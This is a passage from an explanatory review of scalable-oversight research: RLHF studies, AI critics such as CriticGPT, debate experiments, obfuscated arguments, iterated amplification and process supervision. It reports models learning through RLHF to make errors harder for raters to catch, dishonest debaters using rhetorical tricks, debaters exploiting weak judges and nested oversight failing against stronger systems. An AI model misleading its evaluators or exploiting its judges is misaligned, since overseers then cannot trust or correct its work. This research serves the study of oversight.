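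Wen's team replies in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, a version of the critique on the forum LessWrong. They say that training software commonly cuts long texts short, and that companies with less computing power than the leading developers may still have to do this. They withheld the story from the reward model to imitate raters who have no time to check a long source. Some real raters are in that position, but the people in the team's experiment had the story, though only for three minutes.

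The programming result looks more reliable. The code cut off about a third of the programming problems, and it limited the length of the programs, which may have encouraged dense, unreadable ones, but Chandna and colleagues write that they would be somewhat surprised if these faults explained most of the effect. The study is good evidence that RLHF can make a model's errors harder to catch, especially when the model cannot easily get better at the task. It provides little evidence about how often that happens in well-run training.

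The study by Wen and colleagues is also better evidence about short time limits than about missing expertise, because its story questions come from the same collection as the reading task that Bowman and colleagues set. Ordinary readers can do that task given enough time. The programming raters may have lacked skill as well as time, since the puzzles were hard and only some raters had done competitive programming. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't compare raters of different ability. The arithmetic of approval applies whatever makes raters accept wrong outputs, but nobody in this exchange measured how much worse the problem gets when raters don't know the subject.

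### Editing work that is better than one's own

People who use AI at work face a similar difficulty when the model's draft is better than anything they could write. In *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, Merali (2025) gave over 500 consultants, data analysts and managers tasks from their own professions, such as revising a report on a company's expansion or interpreting a statistical test. Some worked unaided, and the others used one of 13 AI models that differed in age and in the amount of computation used to train them. Graders with more than five years' experience in the field marked the results out of 7.

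To compare quality, Merali looked only at analytical and writing tasks that needed no outside tools, and had the graders also mark the models' unedited answers. People working without AI averaged 3.52, while those using it averaged about 4.35 whichever model they had. The weakest models' unedited answers scored about 3.3 to 3.7 and the best models' averaged above 6, with scores rising by about half a point for every tenfold increase in training computation. People therefore improved on the weakest models' answers but handed in worse work than the strongest models produced alone.

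Merali concludes that people can improve an AI's work only when it is at most slightly better than their own. Participants had a reason to hand in the better version, because a grade of 5 or more doubled their pay from $15 to $30. If they had recognised that the AI's draft was worth a 6, most would presumably have left it alone.

The participants' grades could also have been lower for reasons other than poor judgment. They were producing work rather than judging it, and some may have barely used the model, asked it for only part of the task, or written a worse prompt than the one behind the unedited answers. If the groups were about equal in size, fewer than about 40 people used each model, so the flat result is not very precise. The tasks were also short, typically 20 to 60 minutes. A cleaner test would show people the AI's draft next to their own edited version and ask which was better.

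The graders could have been wrong too, if they gave high marks to answers that merely read well. *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* gives some reason to worry about this. It reports an experiment with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group, about half of whom worked on a business problem that the researchers had chosen because it was beyond GPT-4, the strongest model available at the time. Of those working without AI, 84% reached the correct answer, compared with 71% of those with GPT-4 and 60% of those who had also received an overview of how to prompt it. But the ratings for coherence rose from 5.86 without AI to 6.90 with it and 7.33 with the overview as well. These consultants were working in their own field, so ordinary professional skill didn't protect them from a fluent wrong answer.

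### Why hiring experts only moves the limit

The GPQA scores suggest that having people judge only work in their own field would help a great deal, but it takes a lot of expert time. For GDPval, an expert took over an hour on average to compare two pieces of work. Patwardhan and colleagues collected nine comparisons per model on each of 220 tasks, or 1,980 in total. At an hour each, evaluating a single model would take one person about a working year, though less if a grader ranked several models' work in one sitting.

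Training needs far more judgments than evaluation. The general reward model in the study by Wen and colleagues learned from 38,716 comparisons by users of a public website, who might spend a minute on each. An expert who spent an hour on each would need about 19 years of full-time work. This is why Wen and colleagues regard panels of experts without time limits as too expensive for large-scale training, even though such panels are the usual source of ground truth. Patwardhan and colleagues built an automatic grader to save money. It agrees with experts 66% of the time, while experts agree with one another 71% of the time, but they don't consider it a full substitute for expert graders.

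Experts can get more work checked in the same amount of time by writing down what to look for. In FrontierFinance, an AI judge's scores had a correlation of 0.204 with the experts' grades when it used a prompt written by someone with no financial training. With the structured rubric, the correlation rose to 0.627, which was still far below the agreement among the human graders who used the rubric.

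Money doesn't help if qualified reviewers are hard to find. The outsiders who scored 34% on GPQA were highly skilled, so the shortage is of people who know the particular subject, not of clever people. Fewer people can check more specialised output, and their number could shrink if professionals lose skills by leaving the work to AI.

Models can also overtake the experts. When GPQA came out, GPT-4 scored 39% on its Diamond subset, the 198 questions that two independent experts both got right and most non-experts got wrong. Epoch AI's *RIP classic benchmarks* now calls GPQA "clearly saturated", meaning the best models score too high for it to tell them apart. Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations*, a catalogue of AI tests, gives the expert and non-expert scores of 65% and 34% in its description of Diamond, but those figures are for the full set. The two experts whose answers decided which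 questions went into Diamond got all of them right by definition, so a model scoring above 65% on Diamond hasn't necessarily beaten experts on that subset. Epoch AI argues more generally that benchmark designers can no longer rely on human experts being better than models at short written questions that are easy to grade, and that the alternatives take more time and money to create.

Some outputs need more than one kind of expert to check them. Suppose an AI drafts the plan for a drug trial. A pharmacologist finds the dose safe for adults with healthy kidneys. A statistician approves the recruitment plan, which reaches the necessary numbers by enrolling many patients over 80. Older people's kidneys often clear drugs more slowly, so the dose may be dangerous for them. The statistician doesn't know that, and the pharmacologist had no reason to study the recruitment plan, so both judge their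 own part correctly and neither notices that the trial is unsafe.

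## Can AI critics and debaters help a non-expert judge?

Experts are scarce and expensive, so researchers have looked for ways to help less qualified people check AI outputs more reliably. Before giving a verdict, these people can question the AI about its answer, read another AI's critique of it, or follow a debate in which two AIs defend opposite answers.

### Sandwiching

These methods are hard to test on outputs that nobody can check, because nobody can tell whether the verdict was right. Sandwiching experiments, which Cotra proposed in 2021, avoid this problem by using tasks that experts can score. The model is more capable than the non-experts it helps but less capable than the experts, hence the name. A method that repeatedly brings non-experts close to the experts' level would deserve more trust on tasks that no expert can score.

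Bowman and colleagues ran a simplified version with their exam questions (from MMLU) and short stories (from QuALITY). Participants could chat with the model but not retrain it, and existing answer keys replaced the experts. Besides accuracy, they measured calibration error, the average gap between how confident people are and how often they are right. Someone who is 80% sure of each answer in a set and gets 70% of them right has a gap of 10 points. All figures in the table are percentages or percentage points.

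| | MMLU accuracy | MMLU calibration error | QuALITY accuracy | QuALITY calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2 | 6 | 48.6 | 17 |
| Model alone, asked directly | 57.2 | 6 | 59.2 | 7 |
| Model alone, best of 20 attempts at reasoning | 65.6 | 16 | 66.9 | 17 |
| People with the model | 75.4 | 12 | 76.8 | 7 |
| Vote of four people with the model | 78.0 | 18 | 86.0 | 11 |
| Published estimates for experts or untimed readers | 90.0 | – | 93.5 | – |

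People using the model did better than either the model or people alone. On the exam questions, though, their confidence predicted their accuracy less well than before. The vote, which gave confident people more weight, reached its maximum confidence of 99% on 84 of the 100 exam questions but was right on only 81% of those. Calibration improved on the stories, perhaps because participants could ask the model for a quotation and look it up in the text. On the exam questions, they had little to check the model's answers against.

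The experiment was small, with four people per task. Bowman and colleagues had excluded a fifth person from each task because those two people's unaided scores (84% and 89%) showed they already had what the model was supposed to supply. Participants also saw the correct answer after every question, which isn't possible when nobody knows it.

A reanalysis in *Confirmation bias* suggests a simpler explanation for the exam result than skilful questioning. People who exchanged more than one message with the model were less likely to be right, which would make sense if many people gave their own answer when they knew it and otherwise accepted the model's. By the same correction for guessing as in the GPQA estimate, people who score 57.2% on four-option questions know about 43% of the answers. If they accept the model's answer on the other 57%, and the model also gets 57.2% of those right, they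 score 0.43 + 0.57 × 0.572, or about 76%, close to the observed 75.4%. This calculation probably overestimates the model's accuracy on those questions, since it may do worse on ones that people also find hard, but it shows that people could have gained this much without judging any of the model's answers. The gain would shrink as models became able to answer every question their users could.

*Confirmation bias* also reports an experiment in which that strategy was less likely to work. Each of 192 people answered four two-option questions, on medicine, contract law, evidence law and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. The researchers chose each person's questions so that the model, when asked directly, got exactly three of the four right. People were right 55% of the time on their own and 71% after talking to the model. They would have reached 75% by accepting every answer it gave.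 Half of them had also read the model's arguments for both options, which made no clear difference overall but helped on the questions the model got wrong.

### Critics that point out flaws

A person who questions a model has to know what to ask. A critic, which is a model trained to describe the flaws in an answer, does the searching and leaves the person to confirm what it finds. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, trained one on summaries that each covered one aspect of a text:

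1. People wrote summaries, and a model learned to imitate them.
2. People wrote critiques of the model's summaries, and the model learned to imitate those as well.
3. People marked which of the model's own critiques were valid and helpful, and the model learned to predict their marks, so that it could rank its critiques.

In the test, people listed every flaw they could find in a summary, with or without eight of the model's critiques. Some summaries contained a flaw that their human writer had hidden on purpose. People found that flaw 45% of the time with the critiques and 27% without. The share of valid points in their lists was about the same (71% with critiques and 73% without), so they did not simply accept everything the critic wrote. People with critiques took only slightly longer.

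The people in this experiment could read the source text and had no time limit, so the critic mainly made up for their limited attention. They were told to read only as much of the text as they needed to write their critiques, and most could presumably have found more flaws by reading all of it.

Code puts more demand on skill. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, trained OpenAI's CriticGPT to review programs written by ChatGPT:

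1. A contractor edits a program to insert a subtle bug and writes down what it is. To keep the bugs difficult, the contractor checks that an existing critic misses the bug in at least one of three attempts.
2. The critic writes several critiques, and the contractor ranks them.
3. A reward model learns to predict the rankings, and reinforcement learning trains the critic to score well with it.

Planting the bugs makes critiques easier to grade when training the critic. Someone who doesn't understand a program may be unable to tell whether a critique of it is right, but the contractor who planted a bug can easily see whether the critique mentions it. Critics that McAleese and colleagues trained without planted bugs did much worse.

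CriticGPT caught substantially more inserted bugs than the human reviewers, who had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each program. For ChatGPT's own mistakes, contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones in 63% of comparisons. McAleese and colleagues think the human reviewers fell short mainly because they wrote shorter reviews, then because they lacked specialised knowledge, and then because some bugs were very hard to find. CriticGPT therefore helped with both limited effort and limited skill, but the experiment doesn't show how much it helped with each.

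The critic also reported bugs that didn't exist. Reviewers who started from its comments wrote more thorough reviews than people working alone and included fewer invented bugs than the critic did. They mainly filtered the critic's comments, often deleting some and seldom adding any.

There are two standard measures for this trade-off. Recall is the share of flawed outputs that a check flags, and precision is the share of flagged outputs that are in fact flawed. The same measures apply to the individual flaws in a program. McAleese and colleagues control the balance by having the model write 28 candidate critiques and choosing the one with the highest value of

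r + k·n,

where r is the reward model's score, n is the number of passages the critique complains about, and k is a number the researchers set. Suppose one critique scores 2.0 with three complaints and another scores 1.4 with six. If k is 0.1, the totals are 2.3 and 2.0, and the shorter critique wins. If k is 0.3, they are 2.9 and 3.2, and the longer one wins. It is more likely to include the real bug and also more likely to include an invented one. McAleese and colleagues say they don't know which balance would be best for training.

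Invented flaws do the most harm when most outputs are sound. Suppose 50 of 1,000 pull requests are flawed, and a critic flags 90% of the flawed ones and 20% of the sound ones. It flags 45 flawed requests and 190 sound ones, so only 19% of its flags are correct. An expert can dismiss the false alarms, but this takes time. A novice who can't tell them from real ones must either reject about four sound requests for every flawed one or ignore the critic.

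McAleese and colleagues also ran a critic on ChatGPT training data, mostly not code, that a rater had called flawless. When the critic reported a problem, a second person who saw the critique agreed that it was serious 24% of the time. Without critiques, a second rater marked down only 6% of "flawless" answers to the same extent. The comparison is somewhat biased in the critic's favor, because the 24% covers only answers it had singled out, but it suggests that a single human rater misses many problems.

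In the payment example, a critic might help the junior developer by explaining what the four lines allow. It wouldn't help the colleague who hasn't heard about the gateway unless the critic had that information. CriticGPT's tests used short pieces of code in a single file, so they don't show whether it would find four bad lines among 600 or a bug that depends on another program.

### Debate

A critic only attacks an answer, so the person has to work out alone whether the attack is fair. In debate, another AI defends the answer. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed the method in *AI safety via debate* (2018). In outline:

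1. Two equally capable AIs receive a question and defend different answers.
2. They take turns making short statements, including objections to what the other has claimed.
3. A person who may know much less than either of them decides who was right.
4. Training rewards the winner, so each AI learns to expose the other's errors and to avoid claims that the other can refute.

Suppose an answer rests on ten claims, each of those rests on ten more, and so on for four levels, which makes 10,000 claims at the bottom. No judge could check them all. But an opponent who knows where the error is can dispute one claim at each level, so the judge has to follow only four claims.

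In the formal version of this argument, the judge can carry out only polynomial-time checks and both debaters play perfectly. Debate can then settle any question in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with memory that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. PSPACE contains all of NP, and most specialists believe it is much larger. However, the honest debater might need an exponential amount of computation, which quickly becomes impossible as problems grow. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) presents versions of debate in which the honest debater needs only a polynomial amount, even against a dishonest opponent who uses exponentially more.

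These results assume a judge who never makes a mistake on the final step. In 2018 nobody had tried debate in ordinary language, and the only experiment in the original proposal used images of handwritten digits.

### Debates about a hidden text

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) tested debate with people in every role, using hard questions about science-fiction stories from QuALITY. The debaters could read the story, but the judge saw only their arguments and the short quotations they chose to reveal, which software marked as genuine. For comparison, other judges questioned a single "consultant", who argued for the wrong answer half the time.

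Judges answered 84% of questions correctly with debate and 74% with a consultant. Debates were also shorter, averaging 2.7 rounds compared with 4.0 for consultancies, and revealed only 3.5% of the story. Dishonest consultants deceived the judge 40% of the time. In 52% of the mistakes judges made with consultants, they failed to get key evidence out of a dishonest consultant, which a debate opponent would have had a reason to quote.

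The judges also said how confident they were, and Michael and colleagues scored them by

S = log₂ p − 0.05t,

where p is the probability the judge gave to the correct answer and t is the number of times the judge asked for another round. Tossing a coin at the start gives log₂ 0.5, or −1. Judges averaged −0.89 with debate, only a little better than the coin despite being right 84% of the time, because the formula punishes confident mistakes heavily. With consultants they averaged −1.24.

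The judges in this experiment had a context bottleneck, because they could understand the stories but weren't allowed to read them. The result suggests that debate is a good way to get missing facts to a judge, at least when the judge can trust the quotations. An opponent who quoted the announcement about the gateway would help the uninformed engineer in the same way. The result is weaker evidence that debate can make up for a judge's lack of skill.

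When GPT-4 played the debaters, the advantage disappeared, with judges right 78% of the time with debate and 80% with a consultant. GPT-4 kept repeating quotations and rarely answered its opponent's points. Khan and colleagues (2024) had more success with AI debaters in the same kind of hidden-text setting. Debates between stronger models helped weaker judges, and making the debaters more persuasive helped further, according to the summary of that work in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026). With consultants, however, Khan and colleagues found that judges became less accurate as the consultants became stronger, according to *Confirmation bias*.

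Kenton and colleagues (2024) used weak AI models as judges across many kinds of task. When the debaters had no text that the judge couldn't see, debate didn't consistently beat having the judge answer alone. Debate may therefore help less than it did in the earlier experiments if the judge has all the facts but lacks skill.

### Debates about unfamiliar subjects

Two recent studies gave human judges debates about real-world claims and hid no text from them. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman et al., 2025) used claims about COVID-19, on which the judges already had strong and differing opinions. After a debate, human judges were right 70.1% of the time, while AI judges that imitated people of various backgrounds and beliefs were right 78.5% of the time. The study is more a test of whether debate can overcome prejudice than of whether it can make up for a lack of training.

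The experiment by Carro and colleagues comes closer to testing judges who lack expertise. They recruited 507 people across several versions of the experiment and picked ten scientific and technical developments that few people know about. About half the judges began with a false general belief, for instance that supersonic passenger aircraft had never existed. They then chose between two more specific statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. With a single consultant instead of a debate, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that could easily be due to chance.

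This result is encouraging but less impressive than it first looks. The debate group began below the 50% expected from guessing, so judges who ignored the debate and guessed at random would also have improved on average. The percentages are consistent with a group of 92 judges, of whom 38 were right before the debate and 53 after. With so few people, 57.6% isn't clearly better than guessing. The questions also required fairly shallow expertise, since many depended on facts that a judge could have looked up. Judging a proof or a drug trial takes skills that a debater can't teach in a few hundred words.

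Groups did better, reaching 65.3% accuracy when Carro and colleagues combined judges' answers and gave more weight to confident ones. In a pooled sample from the same study, judges who were at least 85% sure after the debate were right 75% of the time, compared with 61% for all judges, but only 28% of the sample was that sure.

AI judges gained much less. GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, though that drop may be due to chance. Gemma-3-4B, a much smaller model, fell from 72% to 48%.

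### Assumptions behind critics and debate

The case for debate assumes that a true claim is easier to defend than a false one. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, tested this with AI debates about who committed the crime in a detective story. Their 369 judges, like those in the experiment by Michael and colleagues, lacked context because they hadn't read the story. In most debates, one side used a rhetorical trick: repeating an early impression, reasoning fallaciously, using needless jargon or talking at greater length. The tricks moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points toward the side that used them, whether or not that side was right. Only 30% of judges could say which side had used one.

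The researchers told the models to use the tricks and kept only debates in which the trick had swayed at least one AI judge. The figure therefore shows that people are vulnerable to these tricks, but not how often trained debaters would use them. Carro and colleagues mention other work from 2026 in which debaters trained with a weak AI judge learned to exploit that judge, although training also made the answers to mathematical problems more accurate.

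Judges in the detective study were right 63% of the time when the truthful side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. If the two groups were about equal in size, overall accuracy was about 52%. The effect of speaking order is hard to interpret because there were only four stories and the order within each was fixed, so two of the stories may have been harder to judge. But overall accuracy was well below the 84% in the experiment by Michael and colleagues, whose judges could question the debaters, ask for more rounds and see genuine quotations. Those features may matter as much as hearing from two sides.

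Critics and debaters must also report the flaws they detect. Saunders and colleagues found that models were worse at explaining an answer's flaws to a person than at telling that the answer was flawed, and they found no clear sign that the gap was smaller for larger models. The person checking therefore doesn't hear about some of the flaws the model can detect. Debate gives each side a reason to point out such flaws, but a debater can still fail to do so. Michael and colleagues found that in 46% of the debates that judges got wrong, the honest debater had failed to make good use of evidence in the story.

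Finally, the judge has to be able to follow the last step. In the drug-trial example, either expert could see the danger once someone connected the dose with the patients' ages. Other disputes end in a technical step, such as whether an equation applies to a particular molecule, and then a non-expert can only guess which debater to believe. Judges can also miss simple steps. In 38% of the mistaken debate verdicts, the judge had overlooked a clear argument by the honest side.

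### Arguments in which nobody can find the flaw

The obfuscated-arguments problem, which Beth Barnes described in a 2020 forum post, arises when the honest debater can't locate the error in a dishonest argument. Suppose a dishonest debater argues that a drug is safe for the kidneys in 1,000 small steps, one of which is false. The honest debater has learned from many similar drugs that the conclusion is almost certainly wrong, but it can't find the false step or turn what it has learned into an argument that the judge can check. If it challenges a step at random, it has a 1 in 1,000 chance of picking the false one. If it picks any other step, the judge finds nothing wrong with that step and accepts the conclusion.

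The judge can't simply reject long arguments, because some true conclusions need them. Making the debaters more capable doesn't help either if producing a long, flawed argument remains easier than finding its flaw. The judge can follow just one path of claims only if the opponent knows which path to take, and the opponent may not know when the flaw is hard to find. This also makes it harder to show that a system trained by debate is safe, which *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl et al., 2025) attempts to do.

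Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras replied in 2025 with prover-estimator debate. One AI, the prover, breaks its claim into smaller ones. The other, the estimator, gives each one a probability without having to say which is false. The prover can then contest an estimate as too high or too low, and the debate continues on that claim. In the drug example, the estimator could give each step a probability of 99.9%. If the steps are independent, the chance that all 1,000 are true is about 37% (0.999^1,000), so the argument no longer establishes its conclusion. The dishonest prover doesn't know which step is false either, so it has no good way to show that any particular estimate is wrong.

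An honest prover with a sound chain of 1,000 steps would face the same doubts. The guarantee therefore assumes that a true claim has at least one stable argument, whose conclusion barely changes when the probabilities of its steps change slightly. An argument from several independent lines of evidence may be stable, but a long chain in which every step must hold is not. The reply works where stable arguments exist, though how many important cases have them is an open question. The reply also relies on dividing a judgment into parts, which has its own difficulties.

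### When the AI outgrows its overseer

Even a method that works today may stop working as the gap between judge and AI widens. Engels and colleagues (2025) studied this in four games played by AI models: the party game Mafia, a debate, a contest over a backdoor hidden in code, and a wargame. Their measure of ability was Elo, the rating system used in chess. If two players have ratings R₁ and R₂, the first wins with probability

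1/(1 + 10^((R₂ − R₁)/400)).

Equal ratings give 50%, and a player rated 400 points lower wins about 9% of the time.

The study also considered nested oversight, in which a trusted model oversees a somewhat stronger one, which then helps oversee an even stronger one. According to *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), debate had the highest success rate of the four games for a given gap in ratings, but success fell in every game as the overseen system grew stronger. A chain makes each gap smaller but adds places where oversight can fail. If each of three links works 80% of the time and failures are independent, the whole chain works only 51% of the time. The numbers from games may not apply to real checking, but the decline is a reason not to assume that a method that helps with a slightly stronger model will help with a much stronger one.

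### Use by AI developers

Bodkin and colleagues write that there is no documented case of a leading AI laboratory using such scalable oversight protocols in production, but they cite no survey for this. The claim seems right for debate, where the published work consists of experiments. Carro and colleagues report that in one of these, by Kenton and colleagues in 2026, training by debate reduced a model's tendency to exploit flaws in its reward.

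It is harder to be sure about critics. McAleese and colleagues worked with programs and raters from OpenAI's own training process. When OpenAI announced CriticGPT in 2024, it said it was beginning to integrate similar models into that process, but this doesn't show that routine use followed. The researchers didn't compare a model trained on critic-assisted ratings with one trained on ordinary ratings, because the experiment would have been too expensive. They assume that catching more bugs leads to a better model, and they concede that critics could introduce consistent biases of their own into the ratings.

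## Can hard judgments be divided up, or learned from easier ones?

Critics and debaters help a person judge a whole output. Another option is to split the judgment into parts that people can handle. People can also judge only the cases within their ability and count on the model to generalize correctly to the rest.

### Splitting questions with iterated amplification

Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, proposed iterated amplification for tasks that no single person can perform or evaluate. A person, H, works with several copies of a model, X. The model then learns to give by itself the answers that the group gave together. One round goes like this:

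1. H receives a question and thinks of a smaller question that would help to answer it.
2. A copy of X answers the smaller question. H reads the answer and asks another, up to a fixed number.
3. H combines the answers into an answer to the original question.
4. X trains on the original question and the group's answer, so that it learns to answer such questions directly.
5. The next round uses the improved X, whose copies can handle harder sub-questions.

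At the start X answers at random, so H can answer only questions that need no help. Once X has learned to answer those, H can answer slightly harder questions by splitting them into ones X can answer, and X then learns the harder ones too. To save H's time, another model learns to imitate how H splits questions and combines answers, and it takes H's place in most of the training.

Christiano and colleagues use the example of comparing two designs for a public transit system. The true result would take about ten years to appear. A human expert could instead ask which design would be more useful, which would cost more and what might go wrong. The cost question splits further into construction, maintenance and disruption to the city. The expert then has to decide how much each answer matters, for instance how much risk is acceptable for a cheaper system. The model being trained is supposed to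 learn these value judgments from how the expert combines the answers.

The experiments were much simpler, using five algorithmic puzzles and a fixed program in the role of H. In one puzzle, X is given a rule for rearranging 64 items and has to work out where an item ends up after applying it many times. The program splits "Where is it after 32 applications?" into two questions about 16 applications, with the second starting from the answer to the first. X learned the puzzles almost as quickly as a model trained on correct answers. That model needed tens of millions of correct answers, while X needed the program to split only 6,000 to 24,000 questions per puzzle.

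These results suggest that the training process can work without being given correct answers to the hard questions. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that the results don't show whether people can split real questions this way. Their main reason for optimism is that organisations often outperform individuals. Copies of X should also be easier to coordinate than people because they have no rival interests, and the group only has to do somewhat better than a single copy.

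### Recursive reward modeling

The reward-modeling proposal by Leike and colleagues applies a similar idea to ratings. People first train an agent, A₁, on a narrow task that they can judge unaided. A₁ then helps them evaluate a more capable agent, A₂, which can help them evaluate A₃, and so on. Each new agent learns from rewards based on these assisted judgments, whereas X in the amplification experiments copied the group's answers.

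Suppose A₂ writes fantasy novels. Rating one properly means reading all of it, which is too slow for training. Instead, assistants could summarise the plot, check the grammar and describe how the characters develop. The rater would then combine their reports into a score. Each of these jobs is simpler than writing a novel, so people can train the assistants with ordinary ratings.

The split has to cover everything that matters. If no assistant checks for plagiarism, an agent that copies popular passages could score well. Leike and colleagues suggest having one agent propose a way to split the evaluation and another identify anything the split misses. In the drug-trial example, the second agent might have pointed out that nobody was checking whether the dose suited the elderly patients.

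### Judging a summary of a book

Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021), in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, built a working system of this kind. Their training books were mostly novels and averaged more than 100,000 words. Having people read a whole book before they wrote or judged a summary would have cost over 50 times as much per example. The system works in stages:

1. A program cuts the book into passages, and the model summarises each one.
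2. The program joins a group of these summaries, typically 10 to 13, and the model summarises the result.
3. This continues until one summary covers the whole book.
4. For training, a person takes one summarising task from any stage, reads its input and chooses the better of two summaries. A reward model learns from these choices. People also write some summaries themselves for the model to imitate.

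Wu and colleagues had raters judge each summary only against the text it was made from, so a rater at the final stage reads a few pages of section summaries instead of the novel. This makes judging quick, but a summary can be faithful to its input and still be wrong about the book.

To test the system, two people read each of 40 popular books from 2020 and scored the summaries from 1 to 7. More than 5% of the best model's summaries received a 6 and more than 15% received a 5. On average, though, the model's summaries were much worse than those written by people and often read like lists of events.

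The method mainly helps when there is too much to read, because most fluent readers could judge such a summary after reading the book. It provides weaker evidence about whether dividing up a task helps people who lack the expertise to judge it. A page from a quantum physics textbook is quicker to read than the whole book, but someone who has never studied physics still can't judge a summary of that page.

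### When the parts depend on one another

Decomposition assumes that people can judge the parts separately, but splitting the work to reduce how much each person has to check can also remove the context they need. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks the main character for her hand. The rest of the chapter makes clear that he wants a dance, but a model that saw only the passage summarised it as a marriage proposal. A rater who saw only that passage could easily have accepted the summary, and a rater at the next stage would have seen only the mistaken version.

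The model did see some earlier summaries, and dividing the book better might keep related passages together, but Wu and colleagues doubt that this would solve everything. For example, growing resentment between two characters may be a major theme but show only in details that are each too minor for a chapter summary.

A second assumption is that errors don't compound, which Leike and colleagues left as an open question. Errors did compound in the book experiment, where whole-book summaries scored significantly lower than summaries in any of the separate tasks. Training on tasks from every stage worked no better than training on the first group of passages and the summary that combined them. The problem was milder in the amplification experiments. Accuracy fell slightly at each extra level because one correct answer required several correct sub-answers.

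Suppose a question is split into three, each of those into three more, and each of those into three again. Counting the original, there are 1 + 3 + 9 + 27 = 40 questions to answer. If each answer is right 99% of the time, errors are independent and any error spoils the result, the final answer is right 67% of the time (0.99⁴⁰). If each answer is right 95% of the time, that falls to 13%.

This is close to a worst case, because a good split can include cross-checks. In one of the amplification puzzles, the program has to find the distance between two points in a network. It queries X for the first stop along the route, then tests whether that stop is next to the starting point. If it isn't, the program returns "inconclusive" instead of building on the mistake. A summary of a novel's theme can't be tested this simply.

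### Supervising each step of reasoning

A step-by-step solution to a mathematical problem is already divided into parts. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) used such solutions to compare two ways of training a reward model. Outcome supervision trains the model on whether each solution's final answer is right, while process supervision trains it on a judgment of each step.

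For process supervision, people marked the steps in each solution as positive, negative or neutral, and the training labels stopped at the first mistake. The dataset, PRM800K, has 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. Lightman and colleagues chose wrong solutions that the current reward model rated highly, to make good use of people's time. In a smaller simulation, selecting convincing solutions in a similar way made each label about 2.6 times as useful.

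The process reward model estimates the probability that each step is correct and multiplies these probabilities to score the whole solution. One doubtful step can therefore give the whole solution a low score. A solution with ten steps at 0.98 each scores 0.82, while one with nine steps at 0.99 and one at 0.30 scores 0.27.

Lightman and colleagues tested the reward models by having each choose the best of many solutions to a problem. The process model chose a correct solution for 78.2% of 500 competition problems, well above the rates for the outcome model and for a majority vote among the solutions. On 234 questions from newer mathematics and science exams, the process model scored 72.9%, the outcome model 63.8% and the majority vote 61.3%.

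The reward models had trained on different solutions, which could have explained the difference. Lightman and colleagues therefore trained smaller models on identical solutions, labelled by the large process model instead of by people, and process supervision still performed better. One advantage is that it doesn't reward solutions that reach the right answer through bad reasoning. But they note that an earlier study, by Uesato and colleagues in 2022, found that process and outcome supervision led to similar final performance on grade-school problems.

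Process supervision still requires skill, because someone who can't follow algebra can't judge a line of it. Its advantage is getting more information from much the same work. Without a known answer to compare with, a checker already has to look for the first mistake to decide whether a solution is correct, and a process label also records where that mistake is.

### What later work on step checking found

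Much of the later research tries to avoid paying people for step labels. *LeanPRM* (2026) describes one method, Math-Shepherd, which judges a step by having a model continue the solution from that point several times. If six of eight continuations reach the known answer, the step might score 0.75. This doesn't help with questions whose answers nobody knows. LeanPRM takes labels from proofs in Lean, a formal language in which a computer can verify each step, and uses them to train a model that checks proofs written in ordinary language.

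ProcessBench tests whether a model can find the first mistake in a mathematical solution or recognise that there is none. As *Process Reward Models Meet Planning* (2026) explains, the score is

F1 = 2ab/(a + b),

where a is accuracy on flawed solutions and b is accuracy on sound ones. A checker that approves everything gets zero.

*Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (2025) reports that a benchmark's creators found that process reward models typically failed to generalize beyond the school and competition problems in two common datasets. The reward models also did worse than general language models prompted to criticise each step. Good labels seem to matter. In a comparison by *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026), a model with additional large-scale process supervision had the best overall score, while a model trained on automatically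 guessed step labels scored very low.

The weakness extends beyond mathematics. *LSR-Ben* (2026) tested checkers on logical and scientific reasoning and found that existing process reward models tended to overlook errors, while general language models tended to report too many. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) suggests that process reward models overlook errors because positive labels can outnumber negative ones, as even a wrong solution often begins with many correct steps. The models then learn to reward steps that are fluent and locally plausible.

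Steps also depend on one another more than they appear to. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) points out that once a solution contains an error, later steps inherit it, so calling any one of them correct or incorrect has no clear meaning. It therefore labels all the steps up to a given point as a unit. *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026) found that a model rewarded only for its steps often produced reasoning that was plausible line by line but contradictory as a whole. Judging steps in isolation could be expected to have this effect, although the model was very small, with half a billion parameters.

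For AI agents, it can be unclear what counts as a correct step. An agent working on the payment fix might open the file that checks signatures, and a reviewer can't tell whether that was right until they see what the agent does next. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) notes that the value of such actions has to be estimated from how the task turns out. In *AgentProcessBench* (2026), step scores helped to choose the best of several attempts by an agent, but the success rate was still well below the 77.4% that would come from always picking a successful attempt when there was one.

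### Specialists who can rule out an answer

Some questions cross so many fields that no available expert knows the answer, but an expert may still be able to rule out some answers. For example, a cardiologist who can't diagnose a patient may be sure that the illness isn't heart disease. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) shows how to estimate an AI's accuracy from such judgments.

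Each question has K possible answers, each in a different specialist's field. The evaluator picks one specialist at random and asks whether the right answer is in that field. A "yes" identifies the right answer, while a "no" rules out one wrong answer, which is equally likely to be any of the wrong ones because the specialist was picked at random.

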